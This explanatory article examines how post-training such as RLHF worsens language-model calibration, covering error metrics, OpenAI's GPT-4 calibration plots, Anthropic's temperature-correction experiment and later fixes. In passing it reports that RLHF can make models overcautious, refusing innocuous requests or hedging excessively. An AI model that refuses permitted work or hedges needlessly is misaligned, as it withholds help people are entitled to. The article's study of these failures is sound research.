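# Calibration loss from RLHF: a failure that AI developers found by measuring their own models

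## How a language model's confidence is measured

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, or from what it writes about its own certainty. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT, tends to make calibration worse. The best-known evidence is a plot OpenAI published in March 2023, which compares the confidence of its model GPT-4 with its accuracy before and after such training.

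Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that when a system's least confident answers are also the most likely to be wrong, a person can skip them or pass them to an expert. If a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, people who rely on that figure will check too few of them.

### From base model to assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to give more probability to whichever token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The scoring favours probabilities that match frequencies. If a certain phrase continues with the word "rain" seven times in ten, the model's average loss is lowest when it gives "rain" a probability of 70%. The model should therefore be well calibrated at this stage, at least on text that resembles the training data. Researchers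 call the result a base model, and it does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might.

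In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and the kind of answers they want, then train the model to predict those answers token by token, as it did with web text. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Given the same text about 2006, Tülu 3 405B, which went through this stage and later ones, produces two sentences stating that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

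In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, so the model doesn't need an ideal answer to copy. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how highly people would probably rate them. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert stresses that fine-tuning updates the model on each token, while RLHF works on the whole response. The difference in training goal probably matters more for calibration. Tian and colleagues observe that pre-training encourages a model to match the relative frequency of possible answers, whereas RLHF encourages it to concentrate probability on the preferred answer, because that answer earns the reward.

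Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training, and RLHF is only one part of it. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the model is rewarded for correct answers. Comparing a model before and after post-training therefore cannot alone show that RLHF caused a change.

### Calibration and its error score

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains calibration with the usual analogy of weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a number of days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Testing this takes many days with the same forecast, because a single dry day is consistent with a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, each of a language model's answers is either right or wrong, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with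 the share of answers that are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the comparison down to one number. For each bin, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weight it by the share of all answers that fall in the bin, and add up the results:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{mean confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the number of answers overall.

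Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them at 95% confidence and 40 at 55%. It gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 22 of the 40 right (55%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. This model is overconfident, but the ECE doesn't measure direction, so a model that was underconfident by the same margin would also score 0.09.

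### What a low ECE leaves out

A model can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Tian and colleagues mention that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a classifier that answers "cat" each time with 70% confidence also has an ECE of zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be similarly misleading when accuracy is high. A model that is right on 97 questions out of 100 and reports 99% confidence throughout has an ECE of only 0.02, though its confidence is the same for the three wrong answers as for the rest.

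Researchers use two further scores to detect this. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that reports 50% confidence in every answer scores 0.25. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table applies all three scores to the 100 answers above, 70 of which are right, and to two variations on them.

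| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 55% on 40 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.64 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the same 60, 55% on 40 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.64 |

Reporting 70% for every answer removes the calibration error but also all the useful information, and the Brier score hardly changes. Lowering the 95% figures to 80% removes the error and keeps the information. AUROC stays at 0.64 because the answers are still ranked in the same order. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rescaling confidence while preserving its order can repair ECE without changing AUROC.

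The Brier score can also be split into parts, using a result from meteorology that *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applies to language models. The score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, plus a calibration term, minus the resolution, which grows as accuracy in the separate bins differs more from the overall average. For the first row of the table, that is 0.21 + 0.0135 − 0.015 = 0.2085. The split explains why, in the paper's test of small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, confidence stated in words had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Once recalibrated, the stated confidence stayed close to the models' average success rate of 28% whether or not an answer was right, so it had only half the resolution of agreement.

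The Brier score can also mislead when a model is nearly always wrong. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that, of the several languages tested, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 41.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, yet its Brier score there was almost its best outside English. The Brier score squares the difference between confidence and correctness, so middling confidence in mostly wrong answers adds little to it. The paper advises against relying on calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance, which seems right.

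### Three places to read confidence

Researchers compute all of these scores from a confidence figure, which they take from the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, or its choice to answer or abstain.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues gave models questions with lettered options and took the probability of each letter as the confidence in that option. Using letters keeps the probability of an answer from being split between different wordings. If a model has to write the answer out, it may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither share shows how sure the model is that the answer is Washington. Reports often give these probabilities as logarithms,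 or logprobs. Many commercial services have not offered them, and the usual substitute is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the most common answer appears. Tian and colleagues did this with ten samples per question.

Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase, such as "almost certain", that a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Anyone with access to a chatbot can obtain it. But the model generates it token by token, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

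A model's confidence can also be measured by whether it answers a question or declines. The abstention rate depends both on how confident the model is and on its threshold, the confidence it requires before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options each. When it had to choose an option, it got 63.7% right. When the prompt allowed it to decline and urged caution, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. It was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. The four models in the study declined between 27% and 82% of the questions, so a high abstention rate may reflect a strict threshold as easily as real doubt.

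A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the same experiments, token-probability confidence and verbalized confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together. Verbalized confidence was worse at predicting whether an answer was right, but each measure helped predict which questions a model would decline.

Ghosh and colleagues asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and separately gave them the same questions under a scoring rule that awarded one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one, and gave nothing for a pass. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on 26.8% of those questions. The stated figure, the decision to pass, or both were therefore poor measures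 of how sure the models were. Anyone who reports that a kind of training damaged calibration has to specify which measure they used.

### Why ECE figures from different papers do not line up

Researchers compute ECE in several ways, and the most familiar source of trouble is the choice of bins. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal ranges, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, applied both methods, with ten bins each, to the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins. The model's stated confidences clustered on a few round numbers, which left most of the equal-width bins empty or nearly so. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins to avoid such sparse bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration,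 and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next.

Chance also raises the measured error when bins contain few answers. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 70% confidence will get exactly seven right only about a quarter of the time. Every other outcome adds to its ECE, because ECE uses absolute gaps, which can't cancel each other out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found, for image classifiers, that binned ECE can overstate the true error and that bins with equal numbers of predictions generally distort it less.

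Measured calibration also depends on which probabilities are included. On a four-option question, a model gives some probability to the three options it does not pick. Kadavath and colleagues include every option in their calibration charts but, following the convention in the field, only the top answer in their ECE, and they note that this makes the ECE larger. Their charts and ECE figures are therefore based on different sets of predictions.

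ECE can be calculated from either absolute or squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Tian and colleagues square each gap before averaging, which changes the ECE in the worked example from 0.09 to 0.0135 for the same model. The square root of 0.0135 is 0.116, which corresponds to the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error that Kadavath and colleagues report alongside their ECE. Tian and colleagues also use "AUC" to mean the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not AUROC.

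Expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on how confidences are binned, so an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in another cannot show which model is better calibrated. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable when it calculates ECE the same way throughout. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applies five binning rules to the same confidences and reports ECEs from 0.133 to 0.156, but under every rule the uncorrected confidences have a higher ECE than either of two corrected versions.

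The choice of measure can affect whether training appears to harm calibration. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared openly available models before and after post-training. By top-answer ECE, calibration improved for some combinations of model and test, such as OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. By a measure that counts every answer option, the error for those same combinations rose or barely changed.

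## OpenAI's before-and-after measurement of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a long account of the model's abilities and risks, the same day. One figure in the report has two calibration plots, the first for the base model and the second for the model after post-training. Both plots use the same exam questions and take confidence from token probabilities, so they come close to a controlled comparison of the model before and after post-training.

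### How OpenAI made the plots

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a standard test for language models. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the post that announced the model, describes MMLU as 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. Each problem has four options, labelled A to D. For every question in a subset of MMLU, OpenAI took the logprob that the model assigned to each of the four letters and sorted these confidences into bins. In the resulting chart, the height of each bar is the share of options in that bin that were right, and a dotted diagonal marks perfect calibration.

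Suppose the model gives A 70%, B 15%, C 10% and D 5%. This question adds four entries to the plot, each in the bin for its own probability. If A is the right answer, the 70% entry counts as right and the other three as wrong. If the model is well calibrated, options at 5% should be right about one time in twenty.

OpenAI printed the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on each plot. It rose from 0.007 for the model labelled "pre-train" to 0.074 for the one labelled "ppo", or from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement-learning algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF.) The base model's bars follow the diagonal closely. After post-training, the gaps are widest at roughly 60% to 90% confidence, where options were right less often than their probabilities implied.

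A gap of 7.4 points may sound modest, but it probably understates how far off the model was about the answers it would actually choose. OpenAI doesn't give its formula for the ECE. If it averaged over the same entries that it plotted, three-quarters of them are wrong options, and most of those are easy to give a low probability. Take an invented model that always gives its first choice 95%, splits the other 5% evenly, and is right 80% of the time. Its first choices are a quarter of the entries and have a gap of 15 points. The remaining options average 1.7% confidence but turn out right 6.7% of the time, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is

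$$0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.075,$$

almost the figure for post-trained GPT-4. So an ECE of 0.074, calculated this way, is compatible with a model that overstates its chance of being right by 15 points.

Every question has exactly one right option, and the four probabilities add up to about 100%. Across all the options, then, confidence averages about 25% and accuracy averages exactly 25%. If a model gives some options too much probability, it must give others too little. A plot of this kind therefore cannot show that a model is underconfident overall, although some readers took the second plot to show this about post-trained GPT-4. It can show that a model gives too much probability to the options it rates most likely, as the invented model does.

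### Two sentences under "Limitations"

The GPT-4 report is 98 pages long (Willison, 2023), and the calibration result takes up the figure and two sentences in the section on limitations. There OpenAI writes that, "Interestingly", the pre-trained model is "highly calibrated", and that calibration falls after post-training. In the figure's caption, OpenAI says more bluntly that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The abstract mentions post-training only as improving factuality and adherence to desired behaviour.

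In the launch post, OpenAI repeated the two sentences with one small change: "through our current post-training process, the calibration is reduced." The word "current" suggests that OpenAI thought a different process might avoid the loss. Neither document explains what caused the loss or describes an attempt to fix it.

The caption was also less informative at first. A Chinese translation, *Paper:《GPT-4 Technical Report》的翻译与解读*, preserves what appears to be the original wording, in which the model's confidence "closely matches the probability of being correct", with no explanation of where that confidence came from. Only a later version specifies that it came from the logprobs of the four letters. The plots contain no verbalized confidence, but some readers of the earlier caption reasonably assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how sure it was and plotted the replies. They inferred that RLHF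 had taught the model to exaggerate.

### Exam scores barely moved

OpenAI also ran both versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams designed for people. It reports that the base model averaged 73.7% across the exams and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model's exam ability comes mainly from pre-training. These two scores alone would not have revealed the calibration loss.

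Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which letter the model gives the highest probability. If a model gives the four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% before post-training, and 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% afterwards, it picks the same letter both times, but its confidence in that letter has more than doubled. Post-training could do this on every question without changing the exam score, and only a test that compares the probabilities with how often the model is right would detect it.

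OpenAI explains in the launch post that RLHF doesn't improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". So the score stayed level partly because OpenAI evidently worked to maintain it. Neither document mentions similar work on calibration, which may partly explain why calibration got worse while accuracy held steady.

The exam scores and the calibration plots don't cover the same questions. GPT-4's published MMLU score of 86.4% is for the base model, with five worked examples in each prompt. The published exam results, including a score in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, are for the post-trained model. OpenAI doesn't report either version's accuracy on the MMLU subset used for the plots, so some of the rise in calibration error could come from lower accuracy on those questions, with confidence unchanged. The exam averages make this unlikely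 to be the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out.

On TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with tempting false answers such as common sayings, the base GPT-4 model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but OpenAI found a large improvement after RLHF. The same training hardly affected the accuracy of its answers on a set of exams and damaged the model's calibration on a third set of questions.

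### Cautious wording and confident probabilities

Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI warns that models can become too cautious after RLHF, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". A model can sound underconfident because it hedges too much and still be overconfident on the calibration plot, since the two findings use different measures of confidence.

A hedge is part of the model's output, so RLHF can reward it. If raters like a disclaimer in answers about medicine, the model will learn to add one whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong. It may begin almost every such answer with advice to see a doctor, and assign a very high probability to each word of that advice. The wording then depends on the topic and reveals little about the chance of error.

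OpenAI's MMLU test looked only at the probabilities of four letters, so it did not measure how GPT-4 expresses uncertainty in words. A model could write "this may not be accurate, but the answer is probably B" when it answers freely, yet give B a probability of 97% when it has to name a letter. If answers like this are right 80% of the time, the sentence expresses about the right amount of doubt, but the probability is too high. If a model attached the same sentence to answers it gets right 99% of the time, it would be hedging too much, even if its token probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

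In the system card, a risk assessment attached to the report, OpenAI describes GPT-4's remaining tendency to hedge as "epistemic humility" and worries that it could lead people to rely on the model too much. Users who sometimes see the model hedge may trust it more when it doesn't. That would be reasonable if the model hedged where it was likely to be wrong, but OpenAI warns that it does not always recognise its own limits. The calibration plots don't show how well the hedges match the errors, because they don't include the hedges.

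### What the comparison cannot separate

GPT-4's post-training had several steps. According to the system card, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, with a reward model trained on human rankings. During RLHF, OpenAI also used GPT-4 itself as a classifier to check answers against written rubrics, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The plots show the model only before and after all of these steps, so any of them, alone or in combination, could have worsened its calibration.

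An intermediate plot, made after the supervised stage and before PPO, would have narrowed down which stage caused the calibration loss. Researchers have since made such comparisons on open models. For example, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports much worse calibration after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone. But nobody outside OpenAI could make this comparison on GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

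The prompt format may also matter. A base model continues text, so researchers usually show it a few solved questions and have it predict the letter of the next answer. A chat model is trained to reply to a user's message and often opens with "Sure" or "Certainly", so the probabilities for its first token are a poor guide to its answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so little was known about how much of the calibration error came from the format. OpenAI doesn't describe the prompts behind its plots, but if it used different formats for the two models, part of the gap between them could come from the format.

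OpenAI does not give the size of the MMLU subset either, or explain how it chose the questions. Without the size, readers can't calculate a margin of error for the two figures, though chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Small samples inflate the ECE, so the base model would have been unlikely to score as low as 0.007 on only a few dozen questions. The lack of information about how the questions were chosen is more serious, because MMLU ranges from school subjects to professional law, and a subset drawn from a few subjects might not represent the rest.

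Results from a different exam are more favourable to GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and recorded the probability that the model gave to the option it selected. Where GPT-4's probability averaged 0.96, its answers were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The comparison with GPT-3.5 suggests that the study tested the released, post-trained GPT-4. If so, its most confident medical answers were only about three points too confident. This is consistent with OpenAI's plot, because the result covers only one probability bin and the study didn't compare GPT-4's calibration with the base model's. A post-trained model can be much better calibrated than an older model and still be worse calibrated than it was before its own post-training.

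The plots also don't show whether post-trained GPT-4 still gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, and OpenAI published no AUROC, which would measure this. An ECE of 0.074 could mean that post-training only stretched the probabilities towards 0% or 100%, or that it scrambled their order. Rescaling could recover most of what was lost in the first case, but not in the second.

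### What the plots establish, and how later papers read them

On one set of four-option questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely after it. This is good evidence of a real change, because OpenAI tested both versions of the model on the same questions and was reporting a result unflattering to its own product. This comparison is weak evidence for any particular cause and no evidence about open-ended answers.

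Later papers have often attributed the change shown in the figure to reinforcement learning alone. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reprints the figure as calibration "before (left) and after (right) reinforcement learning", and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) repeats the description. The figure is easy to read this way because the second plot is labeled "ppo", but OpenAI measured the change across the supervised stage as well.

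Kalai and Vempala also read the figure as a trade, in which post-training buys fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements) with worse calibration. Their theory concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch on Tuesday. Suppose 20% of the facts of this kind in the training data appear there exactly once. A model calibrated in their sense must then invent such facts in roughly 20% of the cases where it produces one. In simplified form, their bound is

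$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}.$$

A model can therefore get well below 20% only by becoming miscalibrated.

GPT-4's plots fit this account but don't test it. The theorem concerns calibration on facts a model generates in free text, while Kalai and Vempala caution that the figure comes from a multiple-choice test, where a model can't invent its own answer. The figure also doesn't include hallucination rates. OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy, but comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Finally, the inequality implies that fewer hallucinations may require miscalibration, but a model can become miscalibrated and still hallucinate as much as before.

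## Anthropic's 2022 measurement and the temperature correction

Anthropic published a similar finding in July 2022, eight months before OpenAI published its plots of GPT-4's calibration. In one short section of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF was poorly calibrated, and that changing a single number, the temperature, largely fixed the problem.

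### Good calibration in the base models

Most of the paper is about base models. Anthropic had trained four, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, and Kadavath and colleagues tested them on MMLU, on the large task collection BIG-Bench and on several smaller tests. The largest models were well calibrated when a question had lettered options and the model only had to name a letter. This was true even on LogiQA, a reasoning test that language models find difficult, and on TruthfulQA, which includes tempting false answers. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved questions.

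Calibration depended a good deal on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Calibration was also worse when a model had to write out its chosen answer in full.

### A quick experiment on an RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues then ran what they call "a quick experiment" on a "helpful and harmless" assistant. They had fine-tuned it from the same base models, following the recipe in an earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The assistant appeared "very miscalibrated", which did not surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration on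 all three tests they tried.

Temperature is a number that divides a model's log-probabilities before the model turns them back into probabilities that add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, higher values flatten the distribution, and lower values sharpen it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that people mostly set a language model's temperature by hand to control how varied its text is. In temperature scaling, an established way to correct classifiers, researchers instead choose the value that makes the probabilities fit a set of questions with known answers.

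A chatbot set to a temperature of 2.5 would probably write nonsense. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) asked models to draw samples from specified distributions, and most stopped producing valid outputs somewhere above 1.5. The temperature correction avoids this problem because it changes only how researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters, so the assistant can still write at its usual temperature.

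The one-paragraph description of the experiment omits how the researchers chose 2.5 and what the calibration error was before and after the change. If they tuned the value on the same three tests, the correction looks slightly better than it would on new questions, though tuning a single number leaves little room to overfit three tests at once. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Anthropic's recipe started RLHF from a "context-distilled" model, which had already been trained to behave as if each new conversation followed a long prompt made up mostly of sample conversations with an assistant.

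Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. They said only that the result "provides hope" that good calibration can survive some kinds of fine-tuning.

### Why one temperature can work

The paper offers no mathematical reason for the repair. A standard result about reinforcement learning suggests one, though the experiment did not test it.

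Developers usually don't let RLHF chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which for simplicity can be the base model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the base model gives to answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training tries to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

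where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The best possible solution, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. It becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

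So each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Now suppose that reward rises in step with the base model's own log-probability, so that $r(y) = \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ plus a constant. The factor is then itself a power of the base probability, and the two combine:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove the case in which the reward is exactly the log-probability, where the power is $1 + 1/\beta$. Researchers call this kind of change sharpening because it shifts probability towards answers that were already likely under the base model. Raising probabilities to a power multiplies their logarithms by that power, so dividing the logarithms by the same number and renormalising recovers the base distribution.

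Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 to a question's four options. Raising these to the power 2.5 and renormalising sharpens them to about 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. The ranking doesn't change, so the model still chooses the same answer. But if the base model was well calibrated, answers to which it assigns 0.60 are right 60% of the time, and the sharpened model assigns them a probability of 0.92. A temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities.

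There is some evidence that reward does rise with log-probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs in which people had rated both responses equally correct. People tended to rate the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The paper uses this tendency to explain why chatbots repeat the same few jokes and stories, but the same mechanism would make a model overconfident on exam questions if it carried over to them.

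### Where the explanation is only approximate

If raters reward only right answers, the average reward for an option rises with the base model's probability, because a calibrated model's likelier options are more often right. But the reward rises with the probability itself, not its logarithm, so the new distribution isn't an exact power of the original. In the example above, a reward of this kind that raises the first option from 0.60 to 0.92 leaves the others at about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Applying a temperature of 2.5 then gives 0.58, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.12, which is close enough to the original distribution that the error would hardly show on a calibration plot.

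Rewards unrelated to the base model's probabilities are more harmful. Suppose something about the fourth option appeals to raters, and training multiplies its probability by eight. After renormalising, the four options have probabilities of about 0.35, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.47, and the model now picks the fourth. No temperature can make the first option the most likely again, because dividing every log-probability by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

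The formula also describes an optimum that real training may never reach. In its earlier paper, Anthropic reported a penalty strength of only 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". If $\alpha$ were near 0.6, a penalty that weak would imply a power in the hundreds, and the model would give practically all its probability to one option, which a temperature of 2.5 could not have corrected. Either the link between reward and log-probability was very weak or, more plausibly, training stopped long before the optimum. The reward model also scored conversations, not exam answers, so any sharpening of the letter probabilities was a side effect. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

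Temperature correction is easiest for single-letter answers. With longer answers, RLHF sharpens the distribution over whole responses, while temperature acts on one token at a time. Tomihari and Sato show that the two differ whenever some openings leave more ways to continue than others. For example, a base model might answer "Yes" and stop half the time, and otherwise say "Perhaps" followed by one of four equally likely explanations. Each full "Perhaps" answer then has a probability of 12.5%, against 50% for "Yes". Sharpening whole answers by a power of 2.5 raises the share of "Yes" to 89%. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to the first word then lowers it only to about 70%, still above the original 50%.

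### Does one temperature suffice?

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that a single temperature often repaired very little of the calibration loss. They fitted it on general instructions and replies, then tested three chat models on other tasks. They argue that most tokens in a reply are ordinary connecting words and only a few carry the answer, so a temperature that suits the reply as a whole can leave the answer overconfident.

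Their alternative, adaptive temperature scaling, adds a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. The ranking of possible next tokens still doesn't change. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of having many temperatures. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature with a conventional objective, but trained their network with a new one that pushes the model towards a uniform distribution wherever its prediction was wrong. With two conventional objectives, the same network did worse, at 0.149 and 0.226, so some of the advantage comes from the new objective. On TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, one temperature did nearly as well as adaptive ones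 for Llama-2-13b-Chat (0.065 against 0.061).

A single temperature works much better when researchers fit it on the kind of question they will test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted one this way without an answer key. They ran a base model and a post-trained model on the same questions, kept those on which both chose the same option, and picked the temperature that brought the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They left out the other questions because the base model's confidence there was about a different answer, and including them pushed the temperature far too high. The base model can come from a different developer. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose base version is not public, they used Google's Gemma-3-12B.

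Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), a separate group, ran the most recent test in *SupportCal*. They put the excluded questions back with reduced weight, giving more weight to those where base models assigned the assistant's answer nearly as much probability as their own. They fitted one temperature per model and dataset, on MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and MathQA (mathematical word problems).

| Study | Models and test | Data for fitting the temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
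|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | General instructions | 0.298 | 0.270 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2-13b-Chat, TriviaQA | General instructions | 0.150 | 0.065 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, MedMCQA | MedMCQA with answers | 0.218 | 0.041 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, MedMCQA | MedMCQA without answers | 0.212 | 0.070 |
| *SupportCal* | Average of 12 models, MedMCQA | MedMCQA without answers | 0.319 | 0.051 |
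| *SupportCal* | Average of 7 models, MathQA | MathQA without answers | 0.264 | 0.057 |

A single temperature still removes most of the calibration error on multiple-choice exams, even in models with much more elaborate post-training than Anthropic's 2022 assistant. However, these later studies allow a different temperature for each dataset, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used 2.5 throughout. *Thermometer* (2024) goes further and trains an auxiliary model to estimate a suitable temperature for each task.

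The warning about heavier reinforcement learning has also had a small test. Luo, Wang and colleagues applied a temperature correction to three successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model: after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and after further reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The remaining ECE was 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060, respectively. The slight rise is in the direction Kadavath and colleagues feared, but adjusting the temperature could still correct most of the miscalibration at every stage.

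*SupportCal* also contains evidence against pure sharpening. The median post-trained model chose a different option from its base model on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which can't change which option comes first, so post-training must have done something else as well. Some of the changed answers may have been near-ties, where a small shift can reverse the order, but near-ties are unlikely to account for almost half of the MathQA questions.

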